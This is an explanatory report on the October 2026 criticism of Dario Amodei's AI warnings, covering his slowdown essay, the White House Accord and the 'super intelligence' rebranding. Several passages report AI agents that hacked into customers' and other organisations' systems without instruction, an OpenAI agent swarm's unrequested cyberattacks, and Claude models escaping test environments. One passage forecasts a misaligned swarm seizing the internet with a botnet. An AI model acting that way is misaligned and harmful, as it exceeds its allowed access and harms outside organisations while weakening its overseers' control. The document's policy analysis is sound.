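# Criticism of Dario Amodei's AI warnings by Jensen Huang, Scott Bessent and Bernie Moreno, October 2026

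## What happened between 29 September and 5 October 2026?

Between 29 September and 5 October 2026, three prominent Americans objected to the kind of public warnings about artificial intelligence that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had been giving. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and other executives asked Amodei at the White House on 29 September why he spoke about AI in such extreme terms. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, complained of "alarmism without solutions" in an interview that the news site Axios published on 3 October. In a public letter on 5 October, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach".

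Only Moreno criticised Amodei both publicly and by name. Huang and the others questioned him in private, and the exchange became public through unnamed people who described it to The Wall Street Journal. Bessent spoke on the record, but the remarks that other outlets quoted were about "some of the AI community" and named nobody. After quoting him, Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, noted that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called in September for slower work on the most advanced models. Bessent's remark could refer to Altman or Musk just as easily as to Amodei.

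### What the argument was about

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the few companies that can build them. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software and the internet to carry out tasks with many steps by itself, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. By autumn 2026, frontier models working as agents, alone or in large teams, often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. They could also break into computer systems. CNA's *Trump to host Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, other AI execs* (2026) described rising pressure on the administration after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into customers' systems without being told to.

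Incidents like these feed the fear of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. An AI system that hacks without being instructed to may be acting against its makers' wishes, but people may still be able to stop or correct it. Existential risk is the larger risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Someone can take loss of control seriously and still think extinction far-fetched, so it matters which risk a warning is about. Both were in the news before the week began. On 10 September, Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that US lawmakers were calling for new rules after an Anthropic researcher went public with his fear of the technology escaping human control.

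Amodei, Altman and Musk had proposed a slowdown, which means deliberately improving the capabilities of frontier models more slowly, without halting progress, so that safety work can keep up.

### The four people and what they had at stake

Amodei decides what Anthropic builds and when to release it. He had criticised the White House and his competitors for playing down safety, and had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and extreme unemployment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time and had warned investors in its prospectus about risks from US government action, so a quarrel with Washington could cost it money. However, it might benefit from rules it helped to write. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report, Burke asked what the two companies had to gain from their warnings and pointed to their efforts to shape how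 AI is controlled. But two Democratic senators, citing press reports, wrote that Anthropic executives were among those who objected in May to a draft plan for compulsory government testing, according to 李 in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑"大厂"影响特朗普AI政策*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Huang sells the chips on which AI companies train and run most frontier models. A slowdown would probably reduce or at least delay orders, and he had said in September that he wanted no new AI laws. He holds no government office, but the president listens to him. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) described Donald Trump as increasingly echoing him. During a phone call between the two men from the stage of the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles, Trump said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

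Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is also involved in AI policy. He discussed the risks of AI with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September. He also has a seat on the "Super Intelligence Force", a group led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported the group's creation on 4 October. Members of Congress hold Bessent answerable for how the government tests frontier models. That testing rests on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for reviewing models before their release. If voluntary review proved too weak, some of the blame would fall on Bessent. He therefore had a reason to place responsibility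 with the companies, whatever he believed about the risks.

Moreno is one of a hundred senators and votes on any federal AI law, but a letter from him is not legally binding. His stake was political. Trump had called warnings of AI doom a hoax and had rejected new federal rules, so a Republican senator could criticize the best-known source of such warnings with little risk of angering him. Moreno won his seat in 2024, so he was not on the ballot in the November 2026 midterms.

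### The week, day by day

On Sunday 27 September, two days before this period began, Trump hosted Amodei for a private dinner at the White House. It was their first face-to-face meeting. Mion (2026) reported the dinner that evening in *Trump hosting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for private White House dinner*. Hours earlier, Trump had summed up his position on AI: "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*).

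On Tuesday 29 September, about two dozen chief executives had lunch with Trump in the East Room of the White House. Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, secured the companies' agreement there to the Accord, a non-binding statement of AI safety principles. The official White House photograph of Trump and the executives outside the West Wing is dated 29 September, and CNA published its preview of the event that day, so the accounts that put the lunch on 30 September, when much of the coverage appeared, are wrong.

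The questions to Amodei came around the same time, though accounts differ on where. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, placed them at the lunch. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report, gives a fuller account and places them after the lunch in the Roosevelt Room, where a smaller group of executives was settling the principles with White House aides and advisers. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest with the public. The executives then gathered around Trump outside for the press, and Trump praised Amodei. Later that day the White House published an order, signed by Trump, that renamed AI.

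**Wednesday 30 September.** The show of unity lasted about a day. The Journal's story was out by Wednesday evening in Washington, when 凤凰网 posted its summary (8:49 a.m. on 1 October, Beijing time).

On **Saturday 3 October**, Axios published its interview with Bessent, and Bloomberg reported his remark about alarmism. He otherwise spoke mostly about China and the companies' responsibility for the risks of their own products.

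On **Monday 5 October**, Moreno sent his letter, which Axios was the first to report. According to *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026), his main charge was that Anthropic could not decently invite Americans to buy its shares while warning that its product might kill them. The same day, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. According to 李, they asked whether technology companies had lobbied the government into weaker oversight of AI, and requested answers by 19 October.

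### Why Huang and Moreno speak of "super intelligence"

Moreno's letter uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, but never in the sense that AI researchers give it. He was following President Trump, who announced on 22 September, the day he addressed the United Nations General Assembly, that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. A day later, Tech Times UK pointed out in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) that the term already described hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

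Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, federal agencies are to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" from that date in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording.

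The order does not yet change the legal definition of AI. SI covers everything that federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. That includes spam filters. Only Congress can change the statutes, but Trump told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new definition to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, gave the time limit as 60 days, which ran out on 28 November. Wiley warned that, in the meantime, federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws and international industry standards.

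The renaming makes the dispute over Amodei's warnings harder to follow, because the new term sounds the same as an existing one. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", in two words, including the products that companies sell today. "Superintelligence" as one word usually still means AI far more capable than people, which is what the gravest warnings are about.

Huang actively promoted the new term, using it twice in a post and repeatedly during a panel at the White House. When he said "AI" by mistake, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes Huang and Trump as leading the rebranding, and the label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. At the same time, Huang wanted Amodei to speak less darkly about the technology. The new term and a change in Amodei's tone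 would both help Nvidia if they made the public less wary of its customers' products.

Others were slower to adopt the term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed it within two days, as Combs (2026) reported in *Typos and anger*. Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, still said "the AI community" in the interview that appeared four days after the order. But the administration kept using the new term. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States, and a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might have been involved. Mullin began his reply with "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

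## What had Amodei warned of, and what did he ask for?

The most alarming warning in the news when Huang, Bessent and Moreno objected came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, in reply to a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Amodei's own essay followed on 12 September. It forecast a much smaller disaster that would come sooner, and proposed a plan for avoiding it.

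### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote of the two companies: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

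Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, but he did not accuse either of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own whether to develop this kind of AI.

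Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He wrote that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put his own estimate at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

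Hubinger's figure is an expert's judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it, and other experts give very different figures. It is also unclear whether his estimate was conditional. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered the current risks low and that the 10% applied to future AI without proper safeguards. That would be a weaker claim than an unconditional forecast, since people might yet build the safeguards. The words Stanciuc quotes don't include this condition.

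According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Amodei's essay appeared the following day. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon but would have much the same effect.

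### The essay of 12 September

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then warns of loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, all of which commercial competition makes worse. Anthropic had responded with what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still make money, so its rivals have to compete with it on safety. By September he no longer thought that was enough. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote.

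He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that since roughly the summer this had made AI advance "drastically faster", at Anthropic and across the industry, and that if left unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thought it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

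Amodei extrapolated his best-known forecast from that incident, in which the swarm did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Given how fast capabilities were growing, he worried that in 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller's command. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Counting from the essay's date, that period runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027.

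The claim is frightening but limited. Amodei called it a worry and gave no probability. He was forecasting what a swarm would be able to do, and whether one would do it depends on how well companies align and contain their agents in the meantime. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be on the scale of the costliest American hurricanes. The forecast concerns loss of control and mentions no deaths, though Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails".

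The slowdown he wanted was also limited, with companies taking enough time to align and safeguard each new model and outside bodies confirming that they had. He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if they used that time to work on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wanted people to use the technology.

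It is uncertain how much a delay of a year or two would help. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is a reason to want more time but also to doubt that a year or two would be enough.

Amodei also made slowing down conditional on the United States keeping its lead in AI, because he regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination. He also asked why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

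### Who would have to act

Amodei arranged his proposals in three steps but did not insist on the order, and he expected some to be much harder to achieve than others. Berkowitz quotes requests to the government that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, posted on X the same day.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluators with access like an employee's | Every frontier AI company, and governments to make it compulsory | Amodei, step 1 |
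| Common safety standards | Frontier AI companies in democratic countries | Amodei, step 2 |
| A slower pace, through limits on "unchecked" progress | The same companies together, with government support where the law stands in the way | Amodei, step 2 |
| Coordination with authoritarian states, as far as possible | The United States and other democratic governments | Amodei, step 3 |
| No sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China | The US government | Heck |
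| A national law requiring tests of frontier models | Congress | Heck |
| Power to block the most advanced models if they prove unsafe | Congress to grant it, the government to use it | Heck |

The external evaluators come first because the rest of the plan depends on them. A company that promises to slow down cannot see inside its rivals' training runs, so it has to trust that they are slowing down too. Under Amodei's plan, a team from an outside body such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would work continuously inside each company. It would check whether the company kept to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

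Letting inspectors in was the only step that Anthropic undertook to carry out alone. It did not promise to slow down regardless of what its competitors did. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, called this the first time that an AI company had committed to measures without waiting for others, but also described the measures as modest.

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Some critics saw getting that support as the plan's real purpose. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they did not reject safety talks between the companies and proposed their own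 way to structure them.

Under the third step, China would cooperate with a country that is trying to deny it advanced chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, makes this explicit by describing the step as pursuing coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims are compatible in principle, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms treaties while restricting trade. But the controls give China a reason to suspect that a shared slowdown would serve mainly to keep it behind. The controls would also reduce Nvidia's sales.

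### What was new in September

Amodei had been warning of grave dangers for years, and eight months earlier he had published a long account of them, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "powerful AI" might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. He used the term for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once. The dangers he listed included mass casualties, dictatorships armed with AI, and AI companies themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his line "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

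In the same essay, Amodei criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the loudest and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. He acknowledged that AI might advance more slowly than he imagined and that some or all of the risks might never materialise. He wanted limited rules for the time being, and stronger ones only if there was better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

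Puel recounts that in January Amodei thought slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind about this. The incident with OpenAI's agents was apparently the concrete danger he had been waiting for. The problem of autocracies remained, and his plan addresses it only partly, by keeping the American lead and hoping for some agreement with China.

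Much of what Heck asked for dates from June, when Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. He had been persuaded mainly by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier models could do in cybersecurity. He wanted the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Models above a certain threshold of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and report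 safety incidents promptly.

In the same essay, Amodei welcomed Trump's executive order on voluntary testing as an incremental step. His own proposal went much further, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic executives' reported objections in May to the draft plan for compulsory testing, though they may have objected to the details of that draft. Amodei's version would allow government-licensed private organisations to do the testing, as an alternative to a government agency.

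Anthropic had therefore already supported compulsory tests, the power to block models and controls on chip exports before the September essay. The essay added the call to slow down, the proposal for inspectors inside the companies and the forecast of a possible catastrophe within a year.

### The 25% estimate, the CNN remark and unemployment

The critics were also responding to some of Amodei's spoken remarks, which are vaguer than his essays. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno's letter cites two of them. In one, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, speaking on stage at an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned. The phrase has no deadline or definition, and it could cover a dictatorship that rules with the help of AI as well as human extinction. Comparing his figure with Hubinger's estimate therefore does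 not show that Amodei is the more pessimistic of the two.

Amodei later wrote, in November, that he had long thought it wrong to picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thought the right choices could make the risks very small. He did not withdraw the 25%, and the two statements can both be true if the figure describes what he expects people to do. But anyone who hears only the number he offered will miss that the risk depends on people's choices.

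The other remark by Amodei in the letter is that he agrees with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". He said this to CNN. Stan gives no date, but Amodei must have said it between Coxon's resignation on 8 September and Moreno's letter on 5 October. The 10% figure was Hubinger's own, and the remark does not commit Amodei to it. Amodei also cannot accept everything Coxon said, because Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, while Amodei maintains that the company has tried to put caution before speed.

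Amodei was harsher about his industry in an interview for the CBS programme "Sunday Morning" the day after his essay appeared. "For too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, he said, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He called the exponential rate of progress a "warning sign" and repeated that "We need to slow down." Sixteen days later he had lunch at the White House with some of the industry's leaders.

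His warnings about jobs go back further, to May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The upper figure would approach Great Depression levels, so "extreme unemployment" is a fair description. By June 2026 Amodei had become more guarded, and wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he had spoken up so that governments and businesses could prepare. His proposals included better statistics on lost jobs, insurance for workers who have to accept lower pay, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He also suggested long-term income support if demand for labour fell permanently, possibly funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital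 gains tax.

### Who agreed, and who suspected a motive

Two of Amodei's main competitors backed him within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote on X, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called the external evaluators a great idea and promised that "we will do the same", which made OpenAI the second company to commit to the first step. His post did not address common standards or coordination with China. Reece (2026), a software developer who prefers OpenAI's products, reproduces the post in *Pacing the frontier* and remarks that Altman and Amodei agree on very little.

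Musk's endorsement was shorter: "Dario is right." It committed his company to nothing specific. Musk also had a business interest in Anthropic, which, as Berkowitz noted, is a major customer for his data centre capacity.

In a post that Berkowitz quotes, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for handing Anthropic enormous power over technology and the economy. Anybody can download and run open-source models, which compete with the models that Anthropic sells access to. Amodei does not mention them in his summary of his three steps. But a power to block unsafe models would probably restrict open ones more, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

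The point about Anthropic's market position is harder to dismiss. A slowdown that binds every company tends to keep them in their existing order, and Anthropic was in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing its IPO while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure companies that feared losing ground, but it also means that the leader could expect to stay ahead.

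However, Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei even though a slowdown might leave them both behind Anthropic, and Anthropic accepted inspectors before any rival had promised to. Neither fact establishes Amodei's motives. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still objected to the plan because he thought the AI industry should not be trusted to police itself. Amodei had asked for both the testing law that Heck requested and a slowdown arranged among the companies, and Karpf's objection is weaker against the law.

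## What did Huang ask Amodei at the White House, and why?

Seventeen days after publishing his essay, Amodei signed an agreement that left the AI industry to police itself. At the White House at about the same time, Jensen Huang and other executives asked him why he spoke in public in such extreme terms about AI models' abilities and risks. Amodei answered that it was important to be truthful with the public about what the models could do and not to play down the dangers.

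Little else about the conversation is public. Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey of The Wall Street Journal heard about it from unnamed people familiar with the talks, and only some of those people described Amodei's answer. The accounts by 凤凰网 and Stan both derive from the Journal's story, so they do not corroborate each other. Both attribute the question to a group, name only Huang, and do not quote him, so someone else may have raised the subject. The sources' motives are unclear, because the story would suit both Amodei's critics, by making him look isolated, and Anthropic, by making him look honest under pressure.

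The questions to Amodei probably came after the lunch. According to 凤凰网, Amodei raised concerns about AI safety at the lunch in the East Room, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, replied that the best way to deal with them was for the whole industry to put the new principles into practice. 凤凰网 places the questions to Amodei later, in the Roosevelt Room. Stan places them "at" the lunch but also says they came just after the executives had agreed to sign, so "lunch" probably means the whole visit.

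Zuckerberg's reply addressed the substance of Amodei's proposals, while the reported question was only about his tone. If the principles were enough, the companies would need neither a slowdown nor a new law. Amodei was also without his most useful ally, Sam Altman, who had promised to match Anthropic's offer to let inspectors in. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, came to the White House instead. Elon Musk, who had also endorsed the slowdown, was at the lunch, but he does not appear in the accounts of the later conversation.

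Amodei did not take back his warnings in front of the press. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he said AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

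1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
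4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Recent events prompted the clause about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

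Zuckerberg was the agreement's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Zuckerberg discussed the principles with Huang and circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, and Huang gathered support among the guests. So when Huang and others questioned Amodei, Huang was also trying to hold together an agreement he had helped build. A signatory who kept telling the public that the industry was close to losing control of its products would make that agreement look inadequate.

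Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch. Two weeks earlier, Nadella had endorsed broader third-party testing in an internal memo that Business Insider obtained, so not signing does not necessarily mean opposing outside checks.

The Accord is not legally binding because it is a joint statement. Congress did not pass it, no agency issued it as a regulation, and Trump's signature does not make it law. It sets no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Johnson described its contents as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry", while Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. A company that advertised the Accord's safeguards and then failed to provide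 them might still face a claim for deceiving its customers under existing consumer protection law.

Amodei could sign without contradicting himself, since the Accord contains a weaker version of some of what he had asked for.

| | Amodei's proposals | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | A team from an outside body works continuously inside the company, with access like an employee's | An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work |
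| Common standards | Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on them | The signatories meet regularly to establish them |
| Pace of development | Companies slow down together | No commitment |
| Government power | Compulsory tests, and authority to block unsafe models | None, though laws may follow later |

The outside checks differ more than they may seem to. Amodei's evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). They could therefore notice problems nobody had asked them to look for. An auditor under the Accord checks controls the company designed and reports to the company's own board. None of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to see the findings. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the rules for those audits and regulators can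 punish auditors for bad work.

Both Zuckerberg and Amodei called the Accord "a start", but they probably meant different things. Zuckerberg was presenting an agreement that the whole industry could accept. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only a beginning. The Accord's text supports either reading, because it allows that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

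The signatories took two months to agree on dates. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House then announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but the White House announced no penalty for missing one.

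### Huang's case against new laws and a slowdown

Huang had explained his position two weeks before the lunch, in appearances on consecutive days. The first was at the All-In Summit on 14 September, where Trump telephoned him on stage and called the recent warnings a hoax. Huang was less dismissive. In *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, Scribner (2026) reports that Huang said people should take whistleblowers seriously and credited Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, with "great courage". But he rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science". He also said AI companies should pause or pace their work if they felt their own company was "out of control".

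The next day Huang spoke at Dreamforce, a conference in San Francisco run by the software company Salesforce. Amodei also appeared there and repeated his call for a slowdown. Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can," according to the Guardian's report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes at length. Huang saw no need for new AI laws and wanted the government to enforce the existing ones. He said a company that was unsure whether a product was safe should hold it back until it knew, instead of begging the government to step in.

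These remarks form a coherent argument that a company knows more about its model than any regulator does and can delay it without permission, so executives who believe the model is dangerous have both the power and the duty to stop. On this view, a chief executive who keeps building while asking Washington to restrain the whole industry is handing over his own responsibility. The argument has some force against Anthropic, which had promised to let inspectors in but not to slow down alone.

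It also explains how Huang could praise Coxon and still question Amodei. Coxon had acted on his fears by leaving. Amodei had kept building.

Huang's test is whether a product is safe to release, but several of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 happened earlier, while companies were testing their models. Holding back a product doesn't help an organisation whose systems the model has already entered. The Accord that Huang helped to shape is stricter than his advice on this point because it covers training as well as deployment.

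The other difficulty is competition, because a company that waits may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. Coxon had said that this fear kept researchers working on models they thought were dangerous. Huang might reply that customers will reward caution. At the White House he said, "Safety is how trust is earned," which is plausible for defects that a buyer can see. A bank that uses an AI agent will soon notice if it makes mistakes in the accounts. But the bank cannot know how well the developer contained the next model during training, and the people at risk from an escaped agent may not be the developer's customers.

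Existing law covers some of this. Victims of a hack can sue for negligence, for example. But the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and prosecutors would struggle to prove either about a company whose agent broke in without instructions. Enforcing existing laws is therefore a better answer to AI-assisted fraud, where a human criminal gives the orders, than to loss of control.

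Huang and Trump also both opposed a slowdown. Trump argued that it would only benefit China. According to TechCrunch, Huang told him during the call that "everybody wins in the AI race of America" and that they would not let a slowdown happen. In these remarks, neither man addressed Amodei's proposal, which was conditional on the United States keeping its lead. A critic could reasonably doubt that this condition could be met, but that is different from saying that Amodei was willing to let China win.

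### The quarrel of 2025 and the sale of chips to China

Huang and Amodei had been arguing for well over a year. In spring 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to tighten export controls on advanced chips. It wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia responded that American companies should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales".

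In June 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, Huang said at the VivaTech conference in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thought AI had to be developed in the open to be safe.

Amodei answered on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast on 30 July, in an interview that Fortune (2025) described as an escalation of his "war of words" with Huang. Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only Anthropic could build AI safely, and said he had never claimed anything like that. He was right that Huang had overstated his position. Amodei had argued for rules that would apply to every leading developer, including Anthropic, and for a "race to the top" on safety. Huang could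 still object that such rules would favour a few rich companies in practice, but he had presented that possible effect as Amodei's stated belief.

Huang and Amodei also disagree about whether to sell advanced chips to China. Amodei thinks Chinese AI developers lack these chips more than any other resource, so withholding them is the best way for the United States to stay ahead. Huang argues that a ban gives Chinese companies a protected market in which to develop their own chips, and that America gains more if developers worldwide, including those in China, build on American technology. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure.

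Trump moved towards Huang's position. In April 2025 his administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the following month, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

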